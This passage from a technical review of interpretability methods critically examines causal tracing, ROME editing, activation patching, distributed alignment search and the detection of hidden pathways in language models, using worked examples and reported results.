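Averaging over facts hides further variation. When Meng and colleagues restored the best window for each fact, the probability rose to 23.6% on average, close to the clean 27.0%, while the best window at a fixed location reached only 15.0%. Some of that gap comes from choosing the highest of many noisy results, but the maps for individual facts do differ. For "Windows Media Player", the decisive token was "Windows" rather than the end of the name.

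### Noise or another subject

The corrupted run can use another real subject instead of noise, such as the Colosseum in place of the Eiffel Tower. Zhang and Nanda compared both kinds of corruption in GPT-2 XL on 145 pairs of factual prompts, restoring five MLP outputs at a time at the end of the subject. The effect of restoration peaked clearly around layer 16 with noise, but the peak hardly stood out with a swapped subject. Across window sizes, peaks were two to five times as high with noise as with a swapped subject.

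The measure of recovery also changed which token looked important. After swaps, the last subject token had 4.33 times the total effect of the middle subject tokens when recovery was measured by probability, but only 1.22 times when it was measured by the logit difference between the two answers. After noise, these ratios were 1.74 and 0.77, so the middle tokens had the larger total effect when measured by logit difference.

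Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise puts the model into states it never reached in training. They base this on the IOI task in GPT-2-small, where certain late heads copy the correct name into the answer. On clean prompts, these heads gave that name 0.58 of their attention. Replacing the second mention of the repeated name with the other name makes an ordinary sentence with the opposite answer, and the heads attended to the new correct name in the same way. Adding noise to the second mention instead split their attention, with 0.26 on the correct name and 0.21 on the repeated one.

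This split may only reflect missing information, since a model that cannot tell which name occurs twice should divide its attention between them. Zhang and Nanda found stronger evidence by restoring the heads that normally steer the late heads away from the repeated name. This recovered 1.04 of the clean logit difference after a swap, where 1 is full recovery, but only 0.49 after noise. The restored heads supplied the same clean signal in both cases, so the noise must have disrupted something else the answer depends on.

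Restoration after noise can therefore fail even when the restored site carries the right information. In factual recall, however, noise gave larger recoveries than swaps, so noise doesn't consistently raise or lower recovery. Zhang and Nanda don't claim that the peak under noise is an illusion. In some arithmetic tasks in GPT-J, swaps gave sharper peaks than noise.

They recommend swaps where suitable prompts exist, which seems right for finding what distinguishes one subject from another. A swap avoids strange states, but it also changes what the experiment measures. The effect of restoring a site no longer includes information that both prompts share. The other activations from the Colosseum prompt also push the output towards "Rome", and the restored site's effect has to outweigh theirs. Either difference could make the peak smaller after a swap, even if the noise was not at fault.

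### Editing the layers that tracing picks

If tracing finds where a model stores a fact, changing the weights there should be a good way to change the fact. Meng and colleagues tested this with a method called ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), which makes the model answer "Paris" when asked about the Space Needle. ROME changes one matrix in one MLP. At the last subject token, this matrix W multiplies a vector k, which represents the subject, and the result Wk is the MLP's output. ROME first searches for an output v that makes the model answer "Paris", and then replaces W with

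W′ = W + (v − Wk)uᵀ / (uᵀk).

The vector u depends on k and on the vectors the MLP receives in ordinary text, and its purpose is to limit changes to other facts. Multiplying the new matrix by k gives

W′k = Wk + (v − Wk) = v.

The old output cancels, so the MLP now outputs v for this subject regardless of what it output before. The edit can therefore work even if W stored no information about the Space Needle's location, as long as later layers respond to v. A successful edit shows that a new value at this site can control the answer, which is a form of sufficiency.

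On average across facts, edits around layer 18 of GPT-2 XL generalized best to rephrased prompts, and this is close to the layer where the traces peaked. Meng and colleagues took this agreement as confirmation that the facts are stored there. But two averages can peak in the same layers even if, for individual facts, the strength of the trace does not predict how well an edit will work.

Hase and colleagues checked individual facts. They took 652 facts that GPT-J answered correctly, traced each one with windows of five MLP layers, and edited each one separately at nine of the model's 28 layers. They scored an edit by how far it raised the probability p of the new, false answer, as a share of the largest possible rise:

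rewrite score = (p after − p before) / (1 − p before).

They then used linear regression to predict this score from the traces and from the choice of layer.

| Information used to predict the rewrite score | Variance explained (R²) |
|---|---|
| Tracing effect at the edited layer | 0.016 |
| Choice of layer | 0.947 |
| Both | 0.948 |

At layer 6, the standard choice for ROME in GPT-J, facts with stronger traces were slightly harder to edit. The correlation between trace strength and edit success was −0.13 there and near zero at most layers. Existing methods successfully edited many facts in layers 4 to 9 even though the traces for those facts peaked well outside that range.

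In this first test, there was little variation left for tracing to predict. ROME's average rewrite score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every tested layer except the last, so the R² of 0.947 probably reflects mostly the difference between the last layer and the others. Hase and colleagues repeated the test with four editing methods and five versions of the editing problem, including erasing a fact and strengthening it. Across these, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variance on average, which left more to explain, but tracing still added at most 3.2 percentage points.

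The relationship was clearest in a version designed to resemble tracing. The researchers added noise to the subject, as in the corrupted run, and edited the model to give the correct answer anyway. Tracing then explained an extra 3% of the variance for some editing methods. Even here, editing the same early-to-middle layer for every fact worked better than using the traces to choose a layer.

Hase and colleagues respond to the puzzle by distinguishing causal tracing, which is used to find where the model carries information about a fact during a run, from editing, which is used to find where a change to the weights will best alter the answer. Many layers may be able to store a fact although only some do. They still see value in causal tracing because it drew attention to the last subject token, where ROME works better on average than at other tokens.

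The distinction is sound, and the algebra of ROME makes the mismatch less surprising. Successful edits cannot confirm where the model recalled the original fact. The mismatch also does not show that the fact was recalled somewhere other than where the edit worked, because tracing had not established where it was recalled. Hase and colleagues sometimes write of layers where a fact "is not actually stored", which overstates what a weak trace shows.

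### Several paths to the same fact

Tracing and editing both encourage researchers to look for a single layer. In June 2026, *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* instead investigated which layers the subject's vectors must pass through before the model can answer. The researchers applied two patching operations to 2,000 facts in each of two models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B. One prompt was "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", with the answer "German".

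The first operation, called locking, takes the vectors at Merkel's name after some layer and copies them into all later layers at the same positions, while the rest of the model runs normally. If the answer is still "German", the name needs no more processing after that layer. The earliest such layer for this prompt was layer 9.

The second operation, called isolating, tests which of the earlier layers are needed. The researchers pass Merkel's vectors directly from one chosen layer to the next. The layers in between receive vectors from "The mother tongue of Bill Gates is", so they supply information that favours "English". Starting from the embeddings, the researchers look for the longest jump that still gives "German". Jumping to layer 5 gave "English", but jumping to layer 4 gave "German", so they added layer 4 to the path. The next successful jump was from layer 4 to layer 8.

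To look for a second path, the researchers repeated the search without requiring it to end by the layer that locking had identified.

| Average result | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Layers in the model | 32 | 36 |
| Layer where the first path ends | 4.6 | 8.0 |
| Length of the first path, counting the embedding | 5.9 | 8.0 |
| First paths that skip a layer | 33.1% | 78.6% |
| Facts with a different second path | 80.1% | 82.7% |
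| Layer where the second path ends | 13.9 | 18.1 |
| Length of the second path, counting the embedding | 9.5 | 10.5 |

Most facts needed several layers, and for most of them a different set of layers also worked. In about a third of cases, the researchers could join the start of one path to the end of the other and still get the right answer. The term "non-contiguous" fits Qwen's paths better than Llama's. Two-thirds of Llama's first paths skip no layers, and the average path skips only 0.7.

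The researchers also tested whether the vector at the end of the path is enough by itself. They supplied it to all later layers and gave every earlier layer the vectors for Bill Gates. Llama still gave the correct answer in 55.5% of cases and Qwen in 44.0%. For the remaining facts, other positions evidently needed to read Merkel's vectors from earlier layers too. In about 15% of all paths, they had to do so at layer 0, before the model could plausibly have retrieved the fact. Restoring a state late in the path can therefore fail to recover the answer, even though every step on the path helped produce that state.

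These results are good evidence against the idea that a single layer stores and retrieves each fact. They do not show which layers supply the fact, because a layer can belong to a path without adding any information about Merkel's language. For example, layer 5 might fail to use raw embeddings only because it normally receives vectors that layer 4 has already processed. The paper allows for this and counts layers that prepare or reformat the information as part of the path.

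The second paths are also less certain than the first. When the researchers filled the skipped layers with Merkel's own earlier vectors instead of those for Bill Gates, Llama's second paths ended at layer 17.7 on average rather than 13.9, so their location depends partly on the replacement. The researchers say it is unclear whether the model uses these deeper layers for recall in an ordinary run. As with self-repair, an intervention may bring out an ability that the model normally doesn't use. The greedy search can also miss paths, so there may be more alternatives than it found.

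The paper suggests that its results explain the mismatch between tracing and editing, because an edit could succeed at any necessary step, including one that does not hold the fact. This explanation fits the evidence, but the researchers did not edit any models to test it.

### Restoring part of a state, with equal-sized controls

Like deletion, restoration needs a control for the size of the change. Hu, Wang and colleagues included one in an October 2026 experiment, reported in *Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics*. They gave Qwen3-32B multiple-choice questions and reworded versions of them, and selected 72 cases in which the model answered the original correctly and the reworded version incorrectly. This task isn't simple factual recall, but the reasoning behind the control applies to any restoration.

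They ran the reworded question and, at the last token after layer 54 of 64, moved the vector halfway towards its value for the original question:

h′ = h(reworded) + 0.5 × [h(original) − h(reworded)].

For each case they also tried eight random updates of the same length, and eight more that were perpendicular to the restoring direction.

| Update | Failures corrected | Average change in the correct answer's lead |
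|---|---|---|
| Halfway towards the original | 51.4% | 2.153 |
| Random, equal length | 2.78% | 0.013 |
| Perpendicular, equal length | 1.56% | −0.005 |

The lead is the correct option's logit minus the highest logit among the other options. Random updates of the same length did almost nothing, so the recovery depended on the update's direction and cannot be explained by its size alone.

As in the steering experiments, random directions are an easy control to pass. They are nearly perpendicular to the restoring direction, so the two controls test almost the same thing. Hu and colleagues also point out that the restoring update is, by construction, the most efficient way to approach the original state. Comparing updates of equal length does not show what information the restoring direction carries, which might be little more than "the answer is B".

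They tested this possibility in a later experiment on another set of reworded questions, restoring only the output of layer 54's attention. The natural direction corrected 16 of 37 failures. Directions from other questions with the same correct letter corrected 10 of 148, and random directions corrected none of 148. The letter alone therefore does not account for the effect. The same-letter control is more informative than the random one because it gives the model a plausible alternative signal.

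None of these controls shows where the computation happens, because a component that only relays information would pass them too. In a larger set of 187 failures, replacing the vector entirely while the other positions still held the reworded question corrected 80.7%, so the vector is not a complete bottleneck.

Hu and colleagues also compared layers using updates of equal length, set to half the distance between the two runs at layer 40. The distance was smallest at that layer in every case, so moving halfway at each layer would have given later layers larger updates. The correct answer's lead rose by 0.023 at layer 40, 0.269 at layer 52, 0.465 at layer 54 and 0.417 at layer 56.

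This rules out larger updates as the reason for the peak at layer 54, and Hu and colleagues claim only that corrections are most effective there. Corrections at layer 40 may be less effective because attention has not yet brought the decisive information to the last token. Alternatively, the information may already be there, but later layers may undo the correction as they continue to attend to the reworded question. Blocking attention from the last token to the question after layer 40 in the original run would help distinguish these explanations. If the model still answered correctly, the information must have reached the last token by layer 40.

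## Patching that gives the right answer through the wrong pathway

Patching can put a network in a state that no input produces, and the network may then reach the expected answer through a pathway it never otherwise uses. This can happen when an experiment patches only one direction of an activation, or adds an average difference between two groups of runs, as many do. Patching therefore may not solve the problem that an ablation can give later layers false information, even though the new values come from real runs.

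### A patch that works through an unused unit

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, give an example small enough to check by hand. Four activations, h₁ to h₄, feed three units:

- U1 = ReLU(0.75h₁ + 0.25h₂ + 0.5h₄ − 0.5)
- U2 = ReLU(h₂ − 0.5)
- U3 = ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄)

The score is U1 + U2 + U3. A score above 0 means class A, and a score of 0 means class B. Each class has two natural inputs.

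In mean-difference patching, the experimenter subtracts the average class-B activation from the average class-A activation and adds the result to a class-B run. Here the averages are [0.5, 0.5, 1, 0] for A and [0, 0, 1, 0.5] for B, so the difference is [0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5].

| State | Activations | U1 | U2 | U3 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class A, input 1 | [1, 0, 1, 0] | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
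| Class A, input 2 | [0, 1, 1, 0] | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Class B, input 1 | [0, 0, 1, 0] | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Class B, input 2 | [0, 0, 1, 1] | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Class B, input 1, patched | [0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5] | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Class B, input 2, patched | [0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5] | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

The patch makes the network classify both class-B inputs as class A, as intended. But for input 1, the whole score comes from U3, which is inactive on all four natural inputs. U1 and U2, which normally detect class A, stay at 0.

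Input 2 looks better, because U1 has exactly the value it has on a natural class-A input, and an experimenter who looked only at the three units would see nothing unusual. But h₁ and h₂ only bring U1 up to its threshold. The remaining 0.25 comes from h₄, which is 0 in both class-A inputs and never pushes U1 above zero on natural inputs.

As a check, Grant and colleagues project the patched activation onto the convex hull of class A, the set of all weighted averages of class-A activations. For patched input 1, the nearest point in the hull is [0.5, 0.5, 1, 0], where all three units are 0. The score drops to 0 and the network again assigns the input to class B. They take this as confirmation that the patch worked only by moving the activation outside the natural range.

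The projected point is itself a midpoint that no natural input produces. The hull here is the line of points [t, 1 − t, 1, 0] with t between 0 and 1. U1 is active when t is above 0.5 and U2 when t is below 0.5, so the projection happens to land on the only point on the line that does not count as class A. The activity of U3 is therefore better evidence of a wrong route than the failure after projection.

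### Divergence that matters and divergence that does not

Grant and colleagues call a patched activation divergent if it lies outside the natural range of the class it is meant to imitate. The divergence is harmless if later layers ignore it. If the next step multiplies the activation by a matrix W, any change v with Wv = 0 is harmless, because

W(h + v) = Wh + Wv = Wh.

Patching is also harmless when later layers respond only to the sign of the patched value. Changing that value from 3 to 1 then has no effect, even if 1 never occurs with the rest of the state.

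Divergence is pernicious if it recruits a hidden pathway, a part of the network that is inactive on natural inputs but becomes active and affects the output under the intervention. Grant and colleagues stress that the harm depends on the claim. Because the patch produces its answer through U3, it shows nothing about how the network normally recognizes class A, though this may not matter to someone who only wants to control the model's answers.

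Some pernicious effects of a patch appear only in certain contexts. In an extended version of the network with a third class, C, the output also depends on a context value. The network classifies the patched input 1 as A when the context value is below 0.75 and as C when it is above 0.75. Without the patch, the network chooses C only when the value exceeds 1.25. An experimenter who tested only context values below 0.75 would conclude that the patch had no side effects.

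Divergence is hard to avoid. Suppose natural activations fill a circle of radius 1, and an experimenter copies the first coordinate of (1, 0) into (0, 1). The result is (1, 1), which lies outside the circle, about 1.41 from the centre. Grant and colleagues prove that swapping individual coordinates can move activations outside any convex shape except a box with sides parallel to the axes.

They also measured how far three methods move a language model's activations from their natural distribution: mean-difference patching, reconstruction by sparse autoencoders, and a form of distributed alignment search, which searches for directions to patch. All three moved activations further from that distribution than natural samples were from one another. They note that this does not invalidate the methods' conclusions, because the measurement does not distinguish harmless from pernicious divergence.

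### Matching a network to an algorithm

Distributed alignment search comes from a theory called causal abstraction, which treats a simple algorithm as a summary of a network if interventions on the two have matching effects. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) proposes this theory as a common language for mechanistic interpretability. For the IOI task, in which GPT-2-small has to name the person mentioned only once, a test could go as follows:

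1. Write down an algorithm with named variables. Here, a variable P records whether the repeated name comes first or second, and the algorithm answers with the name in the other position.
2. Choose a site in the network that might hold P.
3. Take a donor prompt and a recipient prompt, and work out what the algorithm would answer on the recipient if P had its value from the donor.
4. Patch the site from the donor into the recipient, and check whether the network gives that answer.

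The patch in step 4 is an interchange intervention, and the share of matching answers over many pairs is the interchange intervention accuracy. The digit task tested rival algorithms in much the same way, using donors that each changed only one of N, B and D.

Even a perfect match does not show where the five-unit network computes the XOR, because C and R would both match an XOR variable perfectly.

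In trained networks a variable often lies along a direction that involves many neurons. Distributed alignment search (DAS) uses gradient descent to find such a direction. If v has length 1, the patched activation is

h′ = h(recipient) + [v·h(donor) − v·h(recipient)]v.

The network's weights stay fixed while DAS adjusts v to make the network give the algorithm's answers as often as possible. Versions with several directions learn a linear change of coordinates and swap some of the new coordinates. Every version favors directions that produce the right answers, whether or not the network normally uses them.

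### The dispute over dormant directions

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed how such a search can go wrong. Its example network turns an input x into three hidden values, (h₁, h₂, h₃) = (x, 0, x), and outputs 2h₂ + h₃, which equals x. The output does not depend on h₁, and h₂ is always 0.

Patching along v = (1, 1, 0)/√2, with x = 5 as the donor and x = 1 as the recipient, changes the hidden values from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1). The output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the donor's answer. Patching h₁ alone would not change the output, because the output does not depend on it, and neither would patching h₂ alone, because h₂ is 0 in both runs. But when the patch is along v, the difference in h₁ between the runs determines how far h₂ moves. Makelov and colleagues call h₁ causally disconnected and h₂ dormant.

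A transformer's MLP can contain many such combinations. In GPT-2-small, each MLP has 3,072 hidden neurons but writes only 768 numbers to the residual stream, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its hidden activations are disconnected from the output. Makelov and colleagues looked for a combination in the MLP of layer 8, counting from 0. In the IOI task, heads in layers 7 and 8 write a signal about the position of the repeated name, and heads from layer 9 onwards read it. The layer-8 MLP lies between them, but earlier work had found no significant contribution from it.

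They trained DAS to make the model behave as if the two names were swapped, and tested the result on new names and sentence templates. The table shows how much the logit difference between the correct name and the repeated one fell. A fall of more than 100% means the model prefers the wrong name on average.

| Patched at the last token | Fall in logit difference | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| DAS direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
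| Same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole MLP activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| DAS direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Same direction without the part that the main name-copying heads ignore | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |

Copying this MLP's whole activation from the donor made the model slightly more confident in the correct name. If the MLP normally carried the position signal, this should have pushed the model towards the wrong name. Makelov and colleagues also replaced the MLP's weights with random matrices and found a direction with an even stronger effect, so patching a direction can work even when the MLP has learned nothing about names.

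Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern for factual recall in GPT-2 XL. Intervening along a single direction could closely imitate many edits made by the model editor ROME, but when they removed the disconnected part of that direction, which does not affect the MLP's output, the rewrite score fell below 0.001. An edit may therefore succeed by activating a dormant pathway through an MLP that never stored the fact. This would explain why Hase and colleagues could edit facts in layers where causal tracing found little effect.

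Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), whose group had developed DAS, reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They regard these directions as discoveries about how networks distribute information. They argue that removing the disconnected part is a bad test because it rejects directions that everyone accepts. In the example network, h₃ carries x, but the output responds only to the direction (0, 2, 1), so removing the disconnected part of (0, 0, 1) leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching with that vector from x = 5 into x = 1 gives an output of 1.8, only 20% of the full effect.

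This calculation assumes that the shortened vector is not rescaled. The patching formula requires a vector of length 1, and rescaling to that length gives an output of 5, the full effect, contrary to Wu and colleagues' claim that rescaling would make the problem worse. But the suspicious direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 also passes the test after rescaling, so this result does not vindicate the test. Because the network's output is a single number, only one direction can affect it, and the example cannot settle whether the test works. Makelov and colleagues themselves call the example's labels artificial, since rotating the hidden layer would exchange the roles of the directions.

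Wu and colleagues also object to the evidence from GPT-2. Patching the MLP direction flipped only 4.2% of answers in a model that gets 91.6% right, and they read this as a failure to find anything. They add that the logit difference can halve when a probability falls from 0.505 to 0.5025. That is true, but the average logit difference here starts at about 3.5, so a 46.7% fall cuts the odds in favour of the correct name from roughly 33 to 1 to about 6 to 1. Several components often contribute to one signal, and three effects of this size could together change the answer.

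Their criticism of the patching experiment on facts is stronger. Makelov and colleagues trained and tested each direction on the same pair of facts, so a direction could pass the test just by producing the donor's answer for that pair. This weakness affects the comparison with ROME less, because ROME also edits one fact at a time.

Wu and colleagues are right that a genuine feature can vary along directions that later layers ignore, so finding a disconnected part does not prove a mistake. But the whole-MLP result does not depend on whether a part is disconnected. It shows that the direction can influence the answer even though the MLP's natural variation does not push the answer the same way. "Illusion" therefore seems a fair word when the claim is about how GPT-2 normally does the task.

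### An alignment map that does the computing

DAS usually allows only linear changes of coordinates. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that without this restriction, and under assumptions they call reasonable, a sufficiently flexible map can align any network with any algorithm. A perfect match would then provide no information about the network.

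The five-unit network illustrates why. An experimenter can describe the operands A and B with two new coordinates, A XOR B and B, without losing information, because these two values determine A. If the experimenter copies the XOR coordinate from a donor and converts back to A and B, the network always gives the donor's answer, and every patched state is an ordinary pair of 0s and 1s. The alignment finds the XOR in units that hold only the operands because the map to the new coordinates computes it.

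Sutter and colleagues call the result a dilemma because, once nonlinear maps are allowed, there is no principled way to balance a map's complexity against its accuracy. Allowing only linear maps keeps the test from being trivial, but it relies on the assumption that networks store variables linearly.

### Pathways planted in four language models

Researchers can't use these arguments to tell whether a particular patch in a real model used a hidden pathway, because nobody knows the true pathway in advance. In September 2026, Liu and Chen avoided this problem in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* by planting hidden pathways. They ran 1,405,500 interventions across 928 configurations, using GPT-2 small, Pythia-1.4B, Pythia-6.9B and Qwen2.5-7B.

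The models had to choose between "is" and "are" after phrases such as "The keys near the cabinet", or between "he" and "she" after phrases such as "The king from Paris said that". In each configuration with planted pathways, Liu and Chen added 24 units to a layer after the patched site. Each unit computes

a(x) = ReLU(u·x − b),

where x is the input to that layer's MLP at the last token and u is a chosen direction. They set b slightly above the largest value of u·x on any test prompt, so every planted unit is 0 on all of them and the model's answers don't change. A patch that pushes the state beyond this limit activates the unit, which then influences the answer.

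Liu and Chen could rerun any intervention with the planted units switched off. They counted a patch as a wrong-mechanism success if it produced the intended answer but the answer reverted without the planted units. There were four kinds of pathway:

- Silent pathways use new units that write their own output.
- Hijack pathways drive one existing neuron.
- Distributed pathways drive 64 existing neurons.
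- In-range pathways drive 128 existing neurons but keep each within its natural range, so that only the combination is unusual.

An obvious way to catch wrong-mechanism successes is to measure how far the patched activation is from natural ones. Liu and Chen tried the distance to the nearest natural activation and the distance to a flat surface fitted to nearby natural activations by principal component analysis (local PCA). They scored each measure by its AUROC, the probability that a random wrong-mechanism success has a larger distance than a random genuine success. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

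Both distances did badly, scoring between 0.21 and 0.46 on the pronoun task and never above 0.62 on either task. Scores below 0.5 mean that the wrong-mechanism successes tended to lie closer to natural activations than the genuine ones. Liu and Chen suggest that a small change to the activations can flip the decision through a planted pathway, while the model's own mechanism often needs a larger change. Discarding the most divergent patches could therefore remove genuine successes and keep wrong-mechanism ones.

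### Clamping later neurons to their normal range

Their alternative looks at what happens after the patch. For each answer, they record the range of every later MLP neuron at the last token on natural prompts that lead to that answer, leaving out the most extreme 0.1% at each end. They then repeat the patched run and force each neuron to stay within its range, layer by layer. If LD is the logit difference after the patch and LD_clamped is the difference with the clamps in place, the Hidden-Pathway Contribution is

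HPC = max(0, sign(LD) × (LD − LD_clamped)) / median |LD on natural prompts|.

Suppose a patch produces a difference of 4, clamping reduces it to 1, and the typical natural difference is 3. Clamping has removed 3, the size of a typical natural difference, so HPC is 3/3, or 1. If a divergence has no effect on later layers, clamping leaves the difference unchanged and HPC is 0. In the ReLU example, clamping U3 to its natural value of 0 would remove the whole score of the patched input 1.

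The table gives the range of AUROCs among successful interventions across all four models and both tasks. For the last column, Liu and Chen projected each layer's activation onto a surface fitted to similar natural activations and then clamped it.

| Planted pathway | Nearest-neighbour distance | HPC with clamping | HPC with local projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent, hijack or distributed | 0.21–0.62 | 0.82–1.00 | 0.82–0.99 |
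| In-range | 0.20–0.54 | 0.39–0.94 | 0.48–0.90 |

The high scores in the upper row follow partly from how Liu and Chen defined a wrong-mechanism success. They defined it as switching a unit off, and clamping a silent unit to 0 is nearly the same operation. They treat these pathways as sanity checks and the in-range ones as the real test.

On in-range pathways, clamping scored 0.94 for verb agreement in GPT-2 but only 0.39 to 0.70 in the three larger models. Local projection raised the scores to 0.73–0.85 in both Pythia models and for verb agreement in Qwen. For pronouns it reached only 0.57 in GPT-2 and 0.48 in Qwen, which is no better than guessing. The ReLU example includes an even harder case, in which all three units exactly match a natural class-A input after the patch on class-B input 2, so neither method could detect anything in those units.

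Some of these scores are also unstable. When Liu and Chen repeated one GPT-2 configuration on different hardware, the number of wrong-mechanism successes fell from 246 out of 1,024 to 66 out of 853, and some scores changed by up to 0.21. Their averages over many configurations are more reliable than the result from any single configuration.

### Searches that seek out the planted route

DAS often got the right answer through the planted pathways. When Liu and Chen trained it on pronouns in models with silent, hijack or distributed pathways, those pathways supplied more than half of the decision margin in 81 to 100% of its successes. For verb agreement, this share of successes was 0.2 to 7% in GPT-2 and 47 to 76% in Qwen. High interchange intervention accuracy is weak evidence about the normal mechanism if a shortcut is easier for the search to find.

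They also ran a restricted version of DAS that could not use the direction found in the unmodified model or the 32 directions along which the site's activations varied most. The search should fail if those directions hold the genuine signal. It still succeeded on pronouns in GPT-2 in 12 to 26% of cases with the same three kinds of pathway, and the planted units dominated every success.

A penalty on unusual later activity helped with ordinary DAS. In GPT-2, it cut the share of pronoun successes that these pathways dominated from at least 98.5% to under 5%, while the success rate fell from 94–98% to 87–89%. It did not fix restricted DAS, where planted pathways still dominated 92–100% of the remaining successes. Grant and colleagues had tried a different penalty, which pulls the patched activation itself towards natural activations. It reduced divergence without lowering accuracy in a 7-billion-parameter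 model, but they warn that a smaller divergence can still activate a hidden pathway.

### How often unmodified models do this

Planted pathways show only that the problem can occur. To estimate how common it is, Liu and Chen applied HPC to models without planted units, adding the IOI task for all but Pythia-1.4B. They counted a success as relying on out-of-range activity if HPC was above 1.

For whole-activation patches, mean-difference patches and ordinary DAS, at most 0.8% of successes relied on out-of-range activity in any combination of GPT-2 or Pythia model and task. The rate was no higher for Qwen in the same tests. When only the leading component and the ordinary DAS direction were excluded, restricted DAS in Pythia-6.9B succeeded 2,232 times across three tasks, and none of those successes relied on out-of-range activity. The genuine signal probably extended beyond the excluded directions.

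Qwen2.5-7B was the exception. With the same restriction, 49 of 154 successes on verb agreement (about 32%) had an HPC above 1. Excluding four components gave 47 of 155 (about 30%). On pronouns the counts were 10 of 71 and 8 of 69, and on IOI there were none. All the cases occurred at the last token and involved normally active neurons driven beyond their usual range, rather than silent ones.

These are candidates, since nobody can switch off an unknown pathway to check. Clamping can also exaggerate a pathway's contribution if later layers react to the clamps. Restricted DAS succeeded in only 6% of its attempts on verb agreement in Qwen, so the 30% describes only those few successes, from a search that had to avoid the most obvious signal. That result is a good reason to distrust this kind of search but little reason to distrust every patch.

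The low rates are also limited as evidence. In models with planted pathways, an HPC above 1 caught 80 to 94% of wrong-mechanism successes from silent, hijack and distributed pathways, but at most 2.6% of those from in-range pathways. The method also clamps only MLP neurons at the last token, so it would miss a hidden route through attention or another position. The results for GPT-2 and Pythia are good evidence that ordinary patches on these tasks rarely depend on individual MLP neurons leaving their normal range, but they provide little evidence about unusual combinations of in-range activations.

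### Finding an XOR among its operands

Even a patch that works only through normal later activity may not show where a network computes something. In the five-unit network, patching along the direction (1, −1)/√2 across A and B copies the difference A − B from the donor and leaves the sum A + B unchanged. With (0, 0) as the recipient and (1, 0) as the donor, A becomes 0.5 and B becomes −0.5. C is then |0.5 − (−0.5)| = 1, and the output is 1, which is the donor's XOR.

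This works for every pair of inputs, so interchange intervention accuracy is 100% with a linear map. The operands take values that no input produces, but C and R take only their ordinary values of 0 and 1, so clamping them changes nothing and HPC is 0. The patch is harmless by Grant and colleagues' definition, yet it assigns the XOR to a stage before C has computed it.

Comparing several sites along the route is more informative. Wu and colleagues did this for the name-position signal in GPT-2-small, training a separate DAS direction at each site. Accuracy was about 11% for the residual stream entering layer 8, 48% for the output of that layer's attention, and 69% for the residual stream leaving the layer. This is reasonable evidence that attention in layer 8 adds much of the signal at the last token, but attention could have copied the signal from an earlier token where it had already formed.

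Wu and colleagues searched for the signal at 16 earlier tokens, where a single direction reached only 3%, and they conclude that the signal emerges at layer 8. But the same kind of search gave 0% for every individual head in layer 8, although the heads' combined output gave 48%. A search for one direction can evidently miss parts of a signal that the model uses, so the 3% result does not rule out that the signal began at the earlier tokens.
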